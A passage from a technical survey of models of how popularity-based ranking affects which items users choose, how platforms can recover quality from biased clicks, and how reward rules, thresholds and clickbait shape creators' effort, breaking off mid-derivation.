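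At c = 3 an accurate ranking would do even better, but the ranking is unlikely to be accurate. With b = 0.3, the leading item gets about 25% of all choices just for leading. The best item gets only about 0.14% from users who go by quality, so it has little chance of catching up with a mediocre item that was lucky early on. A lucky leader is also hard to overtake at c = 1, but it gets only about 4% of all choices, and the rest of the popularity-led choices are spread over many other items. The simulations show the same difference over time: with b = 0.6, average quality soon stopped rising at c = 2 but kept rising at c = 1.

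Relying on popularity always made the ranking less accurate, but only slightly unless b was large. At b ≈ 0.3 and c ≈ 1, users therefore get better items on average, even though some items rank too high or too low.

Ciampaglia and colleagues suggest that a platform could estimate c from how quickly engagement falls with position, and then adjust its reliance on popularity. The useful range is narrow, though, so an error in c could do harm instead of good. The model also assumes, rather unrealistically, that users who go by quality can judge all 1,000 items in the catalogue and that users who go by popularity judge none.

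### The random-subset model

Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues (2022), in *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets*, make an intermediate assumption that each user inspects K items and picks the best of them. Popularity affects only which items the user inspects, and the probability of inspecting an item of popularity rank r is proportional to $r^{-c}$. For example, a shopper looking for a book on Python might read the reviews of three out of a few dozen books and buy the best of the three, without seeing a better one ranked lower.

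In the long run, popularity settles into a stable order, meaning one that users' choices keep reproducing. The order by quality is always stable, but others may be too. With ten items, c = 1 and K = 2, there are four stable orders. Three of them differ from the quality order, but only in how they rank the top two or three items, so popularity is least reliable for the items that matter most.

To find out how many items users must inspect to rule out the wrong orders, Gaeta and colleagues suppose that the second-best item has taken the lead and the best item is second. The best item wins whenever a user inspects it. The second-best wins when a user inspects it but not the best. Let $p_1$ be the probability that a single draw gives the item in the lead, and $p_2$ the probability that it gives the item in second place. If each draw is independent, so that the same item can come up twice, the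 best item regains the lead when

$$1-(1-p_2)^K \;>\; (1-p_2)^K-(1-p_1-p_2)^K$$

With four items and c = 1, $p_1$ is 0.48 and $p_2$ is 0.24. If users inspect two items, the best item gets 42% of choices and the second-best gets 50%, so the second-best stays ranked above the best. If users inspect three, the best item gets 56% and the second-best gets 42%, so the best item moves into first place.

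The condition gives the following minimum values of K:

| Pull of popularity (c) | 100 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 83 |
| 1 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |

Gaeta and colleagues call the range from just above 0 up to 1 the harmful regime, because the minimum K grows without limit as the catalogue grows. In the benign regime, above 1, the minimum levels off at a small number. Under the more realistic assumption that users never inspect the same item twice, the minimum is somewhat lower, and it falls to 2 when c is very large.

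The difference comes from the sum $\sum_r r^{-c}$, which determines how much of users' attention the top items get. When c is 1 or less, this sum keeps growing as the catalogue grows, so each user becomes less likely to inspect either of the top two items, and users rarely compare the two directly. Users mostly compare each with weaker items and choose it, and the leading item is chosen more often because more users see it. When c is above 1, the sum levels off, so the top two keep a fixed share of attention and users compare them often enough for the better one to win. At c = 0, however, both get equal attention, and even a few direct comparisons put the better one ahead.

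Ranking items correctly doesn't guarantee that users choose good ones. With 100 items, c = 0 and K = 2, popularity matches quality perfectly in the long run, but the average choice is about a third of the way down the list. Raising c improves the average choice but concentrates attention, until the best item has a monopoly. A platform that wants to spread attention more evenly may have to choose a value of c in the harmful regime. In one example with 20 items and K = 5, Gaeta and colleagues wanted the best item to get four times as many choices as the second-best. The closest match was c ≈ 0.58, which is safe with 20 items but might not be with thousands.

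Ciampaglia and colleagues found that a strong focus on the top items does harm, but users choose differently in their model. Those who go by popularity take an item without judging it, so focusing on the top mostly protects the leader. In the random-subset model, everyone compares the items they see, so the same focus brings the best items into direct competition.

Gaeta and colleagues also added users who buy the current bestseller without inspecting any items. At c = 0, with 100 items and K = 5, the wrong item can stay on top even if only 0.2% of users do this. When c is above 0, the other users have to inspect more items as the share of bestseller buyers grows, and once that share reaches half, no amount of inspection guarantees the right order.

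### The few-get-richer effect

In the models so far, everyone agrees on which items are better. When Gaeta and colleagues simulated two groups of users with different tastes, they found more than one stable order for almost every value of K, unless c was 0. Germano, Gómez and Le Mens (2019), in *The Few-get-richer*, found a more systematic problem when items fall into two classes and users differ in which class they prefer. Popularity ranking can then send more total traffic to a class when it contains fewer items.

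Suppose a site lists 3 left-leaning and 17 right-leaning news sources, and 100 readers divide equally between the two sides. Each left-leaning source gets about 17 clicks, and each right-leaning one about 3. Popularity ranking therefore moves the left-leaning sources to the top, where they also attract readers who have no preference and click on whatever is easy to reach.

In the model of Germano and colleagues, moving up one place multiplies an item's chance of a click by a factor g greater than 1. With g = 1.22, the value they later estimated from their experiment, a reader with no preference would choose one of the three left-leaning sources 83% of the time. If 17 sources leaned left and 3 leaned right, the same reader would choose a left-leaning source 17% of the time.

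They prove that a class of m items out of N ends up on top, with more than half of the traffic, if

$$m < \frac{N}{1+g}$$

and most users have no preference. With N = 20 and g = 1.22, this covers classes of up to nine items. In simulations, the effect also appeared when many users had a preference, and even when seven times as many users preferred the larger class as preferred the smaller one.

The result depends on how the model defines "no preference". Users with no preference are equally likely to choose either class, however many items it has. Before ranking has any effect, each of the three left-leaning sources is therefore almost six times as likely to get their click as each of the other 17. The smaller class would not have this advantage if these users picked at random from all 20 sources. *Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)* (2018) describes a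 similar effect, which it calls the "advantage of the fewer", in a model where popular websites get more weight but the order is not strict.

Germano and colleagues tested the prediction on 786 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Participants said whether they were a cat person, a dog person or neither, and then chose one of 20 buttons, each of which opened a picture of a cat or a dog. The dog pictures started at the bottom of the list. Across eight groups of about 100 people, the researchers varied the number of dog pictures and either kept the order fixed or sorted the list by clicks.

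| Share of clicks on dog pictures | 17 dogs | 12 dogs | 8 dogs | 3 dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 44% | 37% | 40% | 27% |
| Order by popularity | 53% | 69% | 76% | 71% |
| Order by popularity, simulated with equally mixed groups | 47% | 60% | 67% | 75% |

In the fixed order, 3 dog pictures got fewer clicks than 17, as one would expect, but under popularity ranking they got more. The dog pictures' share of clicks was highest with 8 dog pictures rather than 3, but that group also happened to contain more dog people (64 out of 99, compared with 56 out of 101). In simulated groups with the same mix of people, the share rose steadily as the number of dog pictures fell.

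Each version of the list ran only once, and later participants saw an order that earlier ones had created. As in Music Lab, a rerun might have turned out differently, so the experiment gives weaker evidence than 786 independent choices would. But it still shows that an item can become popular because it has few rivals of its kind, even if it is no better than the others.

This could help users find the few relevant results for an unusual search, but it could also help misinformation spread. Germano and colleagues warn that if many readers want "alternative" news and a platform bans some of the sources, the remaining ones could together get more traffic than all of them did before the ban. They suggest that rankings should take into account the number of items in each class.

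### Estimating quality from biased clicks

Another approach is to ask users directly what they think of an item. *Fair Feed Ranking for Participatory Budgeting* (2026) applies this to platforms where residents propose projects for a city budget. Munich's platform lets people sort proposals by number of comments, which gives heavily discussed proposals more views and therefore more comments, and can put weak proposals on the final ballot. The paper suggests replacing this sorting with FairFeed, which ignores the amount of engagement and asks people to reject, support or stay neutral on each proposal.

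*Disentangling Popularity and Quality* (2025) proposes a way to separate popularity from quality in recommendations. The method relies on numerical ratings, but most platforms have far more clicks than ratings. It would need changes to work with clicks, views or purchases.

Tennenholtz and colleagues try to recover quality from clicks alone. In their model, a user sees a short list and chooses at most one item. Each item has a score:

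$$\text{score} = \text{quality} + \text{effect of popularity} + \text{effect of position}$$

The chance of choosing an item is proportional to e raised to its score. The effect of popularity grows as more people choose the item, up to a maximum that can differ between items and users. Quality in this model is a number on the same scale as the other two effects, not a probability.

The platform sees only clicks. Tennenholtz and colleagues assume it already knows the effect of position and can subtract it, which leaves the sum of quality and popularity. They prove that no method can always separate the two.

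The proof uses two items, shown one at a time. Suppose item 1 has a quality of 0.1 and a maximum popularity effect of 0.9, while item 2 has a quality of −0.1 and a maximum popularity effect of 1.1. Once both effects reach their maximum, both scores are 1, and users click on either item 73% of the time. If the two items swapped values, the platform would then see the same click rates. Only clicks from before the effects reach their maximum could reveal which item is better, and there are too few of them to be sure. Whatever method the platform uses, there is a case in which it keeps showing the worse item to a fixed share of users.

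Quality can be separated from the effect of popularity if some users are more influenced by popularity than others. Suppose regular visitors ignore view counts and newcomers follow them. If a video does well only among newcomers, the count is probably responsible. This inference works as long as users' susceptibility to popularity isn't closely correlated with their taste. Tennenholtz and colleagues state this as a condition on how the user and item features that determine quality correlate with those that determine the effect of popularity.

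Under this condition, their algorithm, the QP Ranker, does the following for each user:

1. It estimates quality and the effect of popularity from past clicks, choosing the values that make those clicks most likely.
2. It picks the list with the highest expected quality, after adding a bonus for lists it is still uncertain about.
3. It uses the new click for future estimates only if every item on the list already has enough clicks for its popularity effect to have reached the maximum.

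The bonus makes the algorithm explore, so some users see items that look worse than the best available. The total quality that users miss out on, compared with the best possible ranking, is called regret.

Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the QP Ranker's regret grows no faster than about √T, where T is the number of users. If T quadruples, this limit roughly doubles, so the limit on average loss per user roughly halves. A method that keeps confusing popularity with quality has regret proportional to T, so its average loss does not shrink toward zero. The QP Ranker's limit is higher when the list is longer, the model has more features, or taste and susceptibility to popularity are harder to tell apart.

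The algorithm also incurs a one-off loss, because items need clicks before their popularity effects stop changing. The upper limit on this loss grows slightly faster than the number of items, and Tennenholtz and colleagues acknowledge that it may be large. The loss mattered less in their simulations than the formula implies, probably because the algorithm didn't need to explore every item. But their catalogue is fixed, and a site that receives new videos every day would keep incurring this loss.

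In simulations, the QP Ranker lost less quality than a version that never explored. It also did much better than a version that explored but ignored the effect of popularity on users, and so ranked poor items too high. The simulated users all behaved as the model assumes. Ignoring popularity's effect may do less harm if people enjoy an item more because it is popular.

### Which assumptions matter most

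How well popularity reflects quality depends largely on how strongly users' own judgement of quality affects their choices. In *Ergodic and Metastable Behavior of Stochastic Popularity Dynamics in Social Networks*, Ravazzi, Frasca and Cocca (2026) simulated 500 users and five channels with qualities from 0.1 to 0.9. The chance that a user engaged with a channel was a weighted average of the channel's quality, its popularity and the engagement of the user's contacts. When quality had a weight of 0.8, the channels' popularity followed their quality. At 0.1, their ranges of popularity overlapped, and a worse channel sometimes became very popular. At 0.01, when nearly all the weight was on popularity, each channel's popularity varied even more widely.

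Whether popularity reflects quality also depends on chance. The model in *A Coupled Friedkin-Johnsen Model of Popularity Dynamics in Social Media* (2025), an earlier paper by the same group, has no randomness. If users' contacts have no influence, popularity in that model depends on quality alone, even though the platform recommends popular channels. This is because worse channels can't gain a lead by luck for the platform to amplify.

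Users also need to compare the best items with one another. This is more likely when the catalogue is small or users focus strongly on the top-ranked items, and less likely when many people buy the bestseller without looking at anything else. Popularity also takes time to reflect quality. In one of Gaeta and colleagues' simulations, with ten items and three groups of users, popularity levelled off only after about a million choices.

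Even careful comparison doesn't help much if users disagree about what is good, because popularity then also depends on how many people share a taste and how many items serve it. A platform that corrects its click data needs users who differ in how they respond to popularity, in ways that don't simply mirror their tastes.

Some evidence suggests that conditions on real sites can be favourable. Gaeta and colleagues cite a 2015 study of Reddit and Hacker News, where users vote on links. It estimated how many votes each article would have received if equal numbers of people had seen it without bias, and found that actual popularity reflected these estimates fairly well. This supports using popularity as a guide to quality on sites where many people read and vote on the same links, but none of these results account for creators who change their work to exploit the platform's estimate of quality.

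## How creators choose quality when they compete for rank

So far, each item has had a given quality that took no effort to produce. In practice, a musician can spend a week or a year on a song. How much effort is worthwhile depends on how much extra attention a better song gets and on how good the rival songs are.

### The creator's problem

A creator's profit is the reward from attention minus the cost of quality:

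$$\text{profit}_i = R_i(q_1, \dots, q_n) - c(q_i)$$

The reward $R_i$ depends on the quality of all n items, because attention that goes to one item can't go to another. The reward may be money, fame or sales elsewhere. The cost c(q) is zero for a worthless item and rises with quality. It doesn't depend on audience size, since copies cost almost nothing.

In a Nash equilibrium, no creator can raise their profit by changing only their own quality. In a pure equilibrium, each creator chooses one quality, while in a mixed equilibrium, each draws a quality at random from a range in which every quality earns the same expected profit. Random choice is plausible for creators who release new work every few days, because they can vary how much effort they put into each item.

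Zhu, Xie and Cheung (2025), in *Entry Barriers in Content Markets*, compare two ways of dividing a total reward of 1 among creators. (The same three researchers built the two-sided model of users and creators.)

- Rank-order rewards depend only on an item's place in the order of quality. A site might pay 1/2 for first place, 1/2 for second and nothing for third.
- Proportional rewards give each creator a share equal to $q_i / \sum_j q_j$.

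If the reward is attention and users ignore other users' choices, proportional rewards are the same as quality ranking with α = 1. As α grows, quality ranking approaches a winner-take-all rank-order scheme.

### Three creators and two rewards

Suppose three creators have the same cost, c(q) = q, and the best two items earn 1/2 each. No pure equilibrium exists. If all three chose the same quality, any of them could guarantee a reward by making a slightly better item, at almost no extra cost. If their qualities differed, the best creator could reduce its cost by lowering its quality to just above the worst creator's.

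In the mixed equilibrium, let F(q) be the probability that a given rival's quality is at most q. A creator who makes an item of quality q comes last only if both rivals do better, which has probability $(1-F(q))^2$. A worthless item earns nothing and costs nothing, so every other quality in the range must also earn zero profit. The expected reward therefore equals the cost:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[1-(1-F(q))^2\right] = q \quad\Rightarrow\quad F(q) = 1-\sqrt{1-2q}$$

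Quality ranges from 0 to 0.5 and averages 1/3. The best of the three items has an expected quality of 0.45. The creators spend the whole reward competing for it.

Lower costs change the picture:

- At c(q) = q/4, all three make perfect items. The site breaks the tie at random, so each earns 1/3 on average and pays 1/4.
- At c(q) = 2q/5, the market splits. Each creator makes a perfect item 77% of the time, and otherwise one with a quality of at most 0.5. Nothing in between is worth making. An item of quality 0.9 would cost 0.36, almost as much as a perfect one at 0.40, but it would lose to every perfect item, so its expected reward is only 0.20.

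In general, all creators make perfect items if producing one costs no more than the average reward, and none do if it costs more than the top reward. Zhu and colleagues concentrate on the second case, which they consider common on platforms where content quickly becomes outdated.

Proportional rewards lead to a pure equilibrium, at least when each further improvement costs no less than the one before. A small improvement brings only a small gain, whereas under the rank-order scheme it can move a creator up a whole place, so creators have no reason to keep outdoing one another. With three creators and c(q) = q, each makes an item of quality 2/9, or about 0.22, and earns a profit of 0.11. Average quality is a third lower than under the rank-order scheme.

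### The best average or the best item

Zhu and colleagues prove that a platform that rewards creators by rank maximizes average quality by giving equal rewards to everyone but the last, if the cost function $c(q)$ is convex, meaning that the marginal cost of quality $q$ never falls as quality rises. Giving everything to the winner maximizes the expected quality of the best item if $c''(q) \le c'(q)^2$. This condition holds for linear costs, for concave costs (where marginal cost falls as quality rises) and for some convex costs, such as $(q+1)^2 - 1$, but it fails for $q^2$ at low quality.

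Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin (2026), in *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity*, instead ask which rule maximizes market efficiency, the average quality of the items users actually see. They assume that producing an item of quality $q$ costs $q^\gamma$, so the cost exponent γ determines how quickly cost rises with quality. (They call it β, but this report already uses β for the strength of popularity ranking.) Doubling quality quadruples the cost at γ = 2 but raises it by only 41% at γ = 1/2.

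Creators earn zero profit, so a creator's expected reward h at a given place in the quality distribution equals $q^\gamma$, the cost of producing quality q. Quality is therefore $h^{1/\gamma}$. The n creators share a total reward of 1, so the average of h is always 1/n, and the platform can change only how unevenly h is spread.

Average quality is the average of $h^{1/\gamma}$. When γ is above 1, the exponent 1/γ is below 1, so this average is highest when h is spread evenly, and the best rule gives equal rewards to everyone but the last. When γ is below 1, the average is highest when h is uneven, so winner-takes-all is best. At γ = 1, the rules give the same average quality as long as last place earns nothing, because a reward for last place would only go to creators who make no effort.

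For the quality that users see, each item counts in proportion to its attention. The relevant quantity is $h \times h^{1/\gamma}$, or $h^{1+1/\gamma}$. This power is above 1 whatever γ is, so winner-takes-all is always best for users. With three creators, the formulas give these results:

| Cost of quality | Average quality, winner-takes-all | Average quality, all but the last | Quality seen by users, winner-takes-all | Quality seen by users, all but the last |
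|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{q}$ (γ = 0.5) | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| $q$ (γ = 1) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| $q^2$ (γ = 2) | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

The conflict between raising average quality and raising the quality of what users see grows with the number of creators. With 100 creators and γ = 2, winner-takes-all gives an average quality of 0.02 across all items, but the items users see have an average quality of 0.67. If every creator except the lowest-ranked gets an equal reward, both figures are about 0.10. Golrezaei and colleagues prove that when γ is above 1, winner-takes-all can fall arbitrarily far behind on average quality as the number of creators grows.

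A platform may care about both, for example because a catalogue full of junk damages its reputation. Golrezaei and colleagues show that, for any weighting of the two goals, the best rule gives a large reward to the winner, nothing to the last-placed creator, and equal rewards to everyone in between. The platform only has to choose the size of the top reward.

Winner-takes-all also concentrates attention as much as possible. The effect is milder in this model because all creators have the same costs and choose quality at random, so a different one can win each round. If some creators had lower costs, they would probably win much more often.

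### What keeps newcomers out

Under rank-order rewards, existing creators already earn zero profit, and a newcomer faces one more rival than each of them did. Suppose three creators with c(q) = q compete under winner-takes-all. An item of quality 0.25 beats any one rival half the time. An existing creator must beat two rivals, so the expected reward is 0.25, which just covers the cost. A newcomer with the same item must beat three, so the expected reward is 0.125 and the newcomer loses money.

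Zhu and colleagues prove that this holds at every quality if the newcomer has the same costs as the others, a perfect item costs more than the total reward, and the newcomer's arrival adds only an unpaid last place. Their theorem doesn't cover a site that always pays everyone but the last, because third place would become paid when a fourth creator arrived. Entry would still be unprofitable in the three-creator example. If each of the top three earned 1/3, a newcomer with an item of quality 0.375 would expect a reward of about 0.29. Both calculations assume that the existing creators don't change their behaviour when the newcomer arrives.

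With convex costs, the barrier keeps average quality from falling towards zero. If creators could keep joining, each of the n creators would expect a reward of at most 1/n and would spend no more than that.

Under proportional rewards, a newcomer enters only if it can produce a modest item at low cost. If two creators each have a cost of $q^2/2$, both choose a quality of 1/2 in equilibrium. Now consider a third creator with a cost of $q^2/2 + 4q$. Its first bit of quality would earn reward at a rate of $1/(1/2+1/2) = 1$ but add cost at a rate of 4, so it produces nothing. More generally, a creator can enter if c′(0), the rate at which the first bit of quality adds cost, is below $1/\sum_j q_j$, where the sum is the other creators' total quality. As more creators with identical costs join, this limit falls to their own c′(0), so anyone with a higher c′(0) is eventually shut out.

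Platforms can also create a barrier deliberately by charging an entry fee. Zhu and colleagues study a fee that goes back into the rewards. Suppose the site that pays 1/2, 1/2 and 0 charges each of the three creators 1/2. It can then pay 1.5 for first place and 0.5 for each of the others. After subtracting the fee, the rewards are 1, 0 and 0, so the contest has become winner-takes-all without the platform cutting any of the original rewards. With c(q) = q, the expected quality of the best item rises from 0.45 to 0.60. The fee doesn't deter anyone from entering here, since even the last creator gets it back. It only lets the platform widen the gap between first place and the rest. A platform that cares more about average quality could use the money to raise the lowest rewards instead.

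With proportional rewards, a fee drives creators out, starting with those who make the worst items. Zhu and colleagues simulated 30 creators, where making an item of quality $q$ cost the first creator $q^2$, the second $2q^2$, and so on up to $30q^2$. Higher fees always reduced the total quality of all items. Small fees improved the best item and measures that give extra weight to good items, but large fees left too few competitors and made these measures worse.

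### Attention as payment

In *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, Chen, Li and Preuss (2026) model creators who differ in ability and want as large an audience as possible. An item's quality is its creator's ability times effort. The platform earns money from advertisements and decides who sees what.

One finding is that the platform should sometimes show people items that aren't worth their time. A bigger audience gives the creator a reason to work harder, which improves the item for everyone else who watches it. The extra attention works like a subsidy to the creator, provided by viewers who would rather have seen something else.

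These subsidies go only to creators above a certain level of ability. Creators just above that level get substantial attention, while those below it get none, which Chen and colleagues call an attention cliff. The cliff arises because attention and effort reinforce each other, so a little attention would produce too little effort to be worth giving. Niche subjects require higher ability because their audiences are small, and a whole subject may disappear from the platform.

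The platform can't observe ability, so it has to reward quality. Creators of somewhat different ability then get similar amounts of attention and make items of similar quality, though the more able ones work less. If the platform can also pay cash, then under a mild condition it will pay only creators above some level of ability and motivate the rest with attention alone.

### When the platform has to learn about quality

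All of these schemes reward quality as soon as an item appears. A real platform has to estimate quality from users' reactions, which takes time, and creators have to choose their level of effort before the platform has that estimate.

Nguyen (2025), in *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic*, studies how newcomers choose quality. A typical algorithm shows a new item to a few people and gives it a much larger audience if it does well. The newcomer's incentive to improve the item depends on how much the improvement raises its chance of passing this test, so a stricter test can weaken the incentive. Suppose the algorithm shows the item to ten people, and the newcomer can raise its quality, meaning the chance that each person accepts it, from 0.5 to 0.6. If the item needs five acceptances to pass, the improvement raises its chance of passing from 62% to 83%. If it needs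 nine, the improvement raises that chance only from 1% to 5%.

Nguyen recommends guaranteeing each newcomer a fixed number of views as early as possible, setting the bar where it is uncertain whether they will pass, and paying a bounty to those who do. The bounty makes up for creators usually receiving only part of the revenue from their work.

Established creators face a different problem. In the model of Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, each creator releases a new item every round. The platform recommends one creator to each user before it knows how good the new items are, so it has to go by the creators' records. It uses Hedge, a standard learning algorithm, which recommends a creator with a probability roughly proportional to

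$$e^{\,\eta\,\times\,\text{total quality of the creator's past items}}$$

The learning rate η controls how strongly the record affects the recommendations. It usually decreases over time, for example as $1/\sqrt{t}$ in round t, so that a few unusual results don't change the recommendations too much.

This caution weakens creators' incentives. An item of quality q, compared with a worthless one, raises the creator's chance of a recommendation in each later round by at most ηq. Suppose a recommendation is worth 1, and creators value a reward in the next round at δ times one today. The total future gain is then at most $\eta q\,\delta/(1-\delta)$. If the item costs $q^\gamma$, with γ above 1, it is worth making only if

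$$q \le \left(\frac{\eta\,\delta}{1-\delta}\right)^{\frac{1}{\gamma-1}}$$

With δ = 0.9 and γ = 2, quality is at most 9η. This bound falls to 0.09 by round 10,000 and 0.009 by round 1,000,000. Hu and colleagues prove a similar result for EXP3, an algorithm for platforms that observe users' reactions only to recommended items. They don't expect real platforms to run exactly these algorithms, but any system that responds slowly to new work could have the same effect. Slow learning makes estimates more reliable when quality is fixed, but gives creators little reason to keep quality high.

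A faster learning rate looks like the obvious remedy, but it can leave the market without a simple equilibrium. Instead, Hu and colleagues add a threshold. If a creator ever releases an item below it, the algorithm stops recommending that creator for good. A creator who cuts corners then saves the cost of one good item but loses all future profits. With n creators sharing the recommendations equally, staying above the threshold is worthwhile if the threshold is slightly below

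$$\left(\frac{\delta}{n}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

With ten creators and the same values of δ and γ, this is 0.3. Quality stays at about that level in every round except the last, when creators can no longer be punished in a later round. If the platform sets the threshold too high, creators accept the punishment rather than meet it. In *Content Creation with Spillovers*, too, the platform sees quality but not effort, and it can withhold attention from creators who perform poorly.

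The threshold falls as n grows, because each creator has a smaller audience to lose. Hu and colleagues therefore designed another algorithm that gives each creator a personal target and assigns users accordingly. If all users share the same taste, the platform can give the whole audience to one creator and demand a quality of almost 0.95. That creator produces better work than competing creators would, because the threat of removal replaces the threat from rivals. If tastes differ, the algorithm can assign different creators to different groups of users.

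These guarantees assume that the platform learns the exact quality of every creator's latest item, including items it didn't recommend. Hu and colleagues leave open whether similar methods would work with feedback only on recommended items. With noisy feedback, the platform could also permanently ban a good creator who was unlucky.

Platforms also have to estimate what users like. They often use regularization, which pulls these estimates towards a neutral value to limit the effect of noise. Wang, Xu and Li (2025), in *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare*, find that platforms should usually regularize less when creators adapt to the estimates, because otherwise creators tailor their work to a distorted estimate of what users like.

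### Clickbait

A platform that rewards engagement may also encourage creators to put effort into clickbait. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) studies creators who choose both an item's quality and its amount of clickbait. Both increase engagement, but clickbait is easier to produce and makes the item worse for users. Quality here means whatever is hard to make and good for users, not the probability that they accept the item. The platform shows each user the most engaging item that the user is willing to consume.

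Creators add clickbait until users are about to leave. To add more without losing users, they have to improve the item, so the best items also have the most clickbait.

Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, who rated tweets from their own feeds. The researchers measured clickbait by the author's anger and quality by the number of likes. The correlation was positive but weak: 0.13 in the feed ranked by engagement and 0.09 in the chronological feed. For non-political tweets in the chronological feed, it was practically zero. Likes are a questionable measure of quality because they are themselves a form of engagement, so the correlation may only show that angry tweets get more likes.

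The model also implies that making clickbait more expensive can lower quality. Suppose two creators compete for a user, and winning is worth 1. A unit of quality costs 1, a unit of clickbait costs κ, and each unit of clickbait cancels the benefit of one unit of quality. Both creators add as much clickbait as quality, so an item of quality q costs (1 + κ)q. The item that the user sees has an average quality of 2/(3(1 + κ)). This is 0.67 if clickbait is free and 0.44 if κ = 0.5, because creators then spend part of their budget on clickbait.

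Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms could therefore raise quality by publishing how their ranking works, which would make it easier to exploit. But in this example, users gain nothing from the higher quality, because the clickbait cancels its benefit for every value of κ. If the platform could rank by quality alone, average quality would be 0.67 and there would be no clickbait.

Engagement ranking can be worse for users than random recommendations. Suppose users get some benefit from an item that took no effort to make. Under random recommendations, creators have no reason to add clickbait, so users keep this benefit. Under engagement ranking, creators add clickbait until some or all of the benefit is gone. Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking is always worse in this case if all users have the same tolerance for clickbait. If tolerance differs, either policy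 can be better.

When users differ in tolerance, ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality. Under engagement ranking, each creator then aims at one group of users, and a small group doesn't justify much investment. In one example, quality ranking leads to more engagement because creators compete for all users and make better items. When all users are alike, engagement ranking produces at least as much engagement as quality ranking.

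A randomized experiment on Twitter supports the concern about users. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that, compared with a chronological feed, engagement ranking amplified emotional tweets hostile to political opponents, and that users did not prefer the political tweets it selected. The experiment measured which existing tweets the ranking selected, not how authors changed their writing in response. Correcting clicks for popularity bias wouldn't solve this problem, because clickbait attracts attention even when nobody can see how popular it is. Immorlica and colleagues suggest asking some users directly about quality.

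### When users stop looking for quality

Users can also reward good work by seeking it out, but this takes effort. In *An Attention Economy Model of Co-Evolution Between Content Quality and Audience Selectivity*, Chujyo, Okada and colleagues (2026) study when users will make that effort. In their model, n creators each make one item per round, and N users each view a fraction σ of the items.

Creators choose between low quality, which is free, and high quality, which costs $c_H$. They earn ρ per view either way. Users can be passive and view items at random, or pay $c_U$ per round to be selective and view high-quality items first. A high-quality item is worth b more to a user than a low-quality one. Over time, both creators and users copy whichever strategy earns more.

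Being selective is pointless if there are no good items to find, and also if all items are good. It pays most when there are just enough good items to fill a selective user's time, which means that a fraction σ of all items are good. A selective user then views nσ good items, whereas a passive user views only nσ². The gain is nσ(1 − σ)b. If

$$n\sigma(1-\sigma)\,b < c_U$$

then selectivity never pays. Users become passive, creators who make good items lose money, and quality collapses whatever the starting point. With 20 creators, σ = 0.5 and b = 1, the largest possible gain is 5, so a cost of 10 leads to collapse. Paying creators more per view wouldn't help, because passive users give good and poor items the same number of views.

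If selectivity can pay, the outcome also depends on creators' rewards. Good and poor items coexist, with only some users selective, if

$$\frac{c_U}{n\sigma b} + \frac{\rho N\sigma}{c_H} > 1$$

One example from Chujyo and colleagues has 20 creators and 100 users, with σ = 0.5, b = 3, ρ = 1 and both costs equal to 2. In equilibrium, 93% of creators make good items, although only about 4% of users are selective. Selective users don't view poor items, and with 100 users even a small difference in views covers the cost of quality. The shares of good creators and selective users rise and fall as they approach this equilibrium. When quality drops, more users become selective, which makes good items worth making again, and fewer users are selective once quality is high.

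If the left-hand side is below 1, all users can remain selective, but only some creators make good items. In an example with a low reward per view, 60% of creators do. Creators also can't sustain high quality if it costs more than ρN, the reward for an item that every user views.

The market can still collapse when both conditions for coexistence hold, because if nearly all creators make poor items and nearly all users are passive, neither side gains by changing first. Chujyo and colleagues found that the market can recover from fairly low levels of quality and selectivity when the coexistence equilibrium is stable. When rewards are too low to make it stable, quality survives only if many creators already make good items or many users already look for them. A platform can reduce the effort of being selective by improving search, labels or recommendations. The researchers tentatively suggest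 that generative AI could increase that effort by adding so much material that good items become harder to find.

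## What each ranking policy does when users and creators both adapt

A creator who gains attention has more reason to improve the next item, and a better item attracts more attention. The ranking then responds to both the attention and the quality. The models in the last three sections included only part of this feedback loop, because either quality was fixed or the platform rewarded it by a fixed rule. In the two-sided model of Zhu and colleagues, users, the platform and creators all respond to one another.

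### One round of the model

At the start of each round, the platform sets each item's visibility from the latest quality and popularity figures. Each item's attention share $s_j$ is then proportional to $v_j\,\phi_j^{\,r}$, as in the trial-offer market with fixed quality.

Each creator then picks the quality that gives the highest profit, $s_j q_j - c_j(q_j)$. Income depends on acceptances, so a better item earns more from the same number of trials. The best choice is the quality at which the marginal cost equals the attention share. If quality costs $p_j q_j^2$, this gives

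$$q_j = \frac{s_j}{2p_j}$$

so a creator with twice the attention makes an item twice as good. Finally, users try the new items and accept some of them. Popularity becomes proportional to $s_j q_j$, and the next round begins.

These creators take their attention share as given and ignore that a better item would make them more popular and, under quality ranking, more visible. Quality ranking therefore gives them no direct incentive to improve, unlike in the contests in the previous section. It only moves attention towards creators who already make good items, and the extra attention gives those creators a reason to improve.

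Creators in the model do not anticipate how users and the ranking will respond in the long run to the quality they choose. Suppose two identical creators have a cost of $q^2$, r is 0.3, and α and β are 0.1 wherever the policy uses them. Each then makes an item of quality 0.25 under every policy. If they did anticipate the long-run response, they would choose about 0.30 under constant ranking, 0.32 under quality ranking, 0.33 under popularity ranking and 0.35 under mixed ranking.

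### Two creators with different costs

The policies have more effect when creators differ. Suppose an item of quality $q$ has a cost of $q^2$ for creator A and $2q^2$ for creator B, with r = 0.3 and constant ranking with equal visibility. If they start with equal attention, A makes an item of quality 0.25 and B makes one of quality 0.125. A gets two thirds of the acceptances, and because users partly follow other users' choices, A's share of attention rises to 55%. A then raises its quality to 0.28 and B lowers its quality to 0.11, which raises A's share to 58%. A's share settles at 63%.

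The same steps work for any of the four policies. Combining them gives the update rule

$$s_j^{\text{new}} \;\propto\; \frac{s_j^{\,2r+\alpha+2\beta}}{p_j^{\,r+\alpha+\beta}}$$

At equilibrium, the new share equals the old one, so

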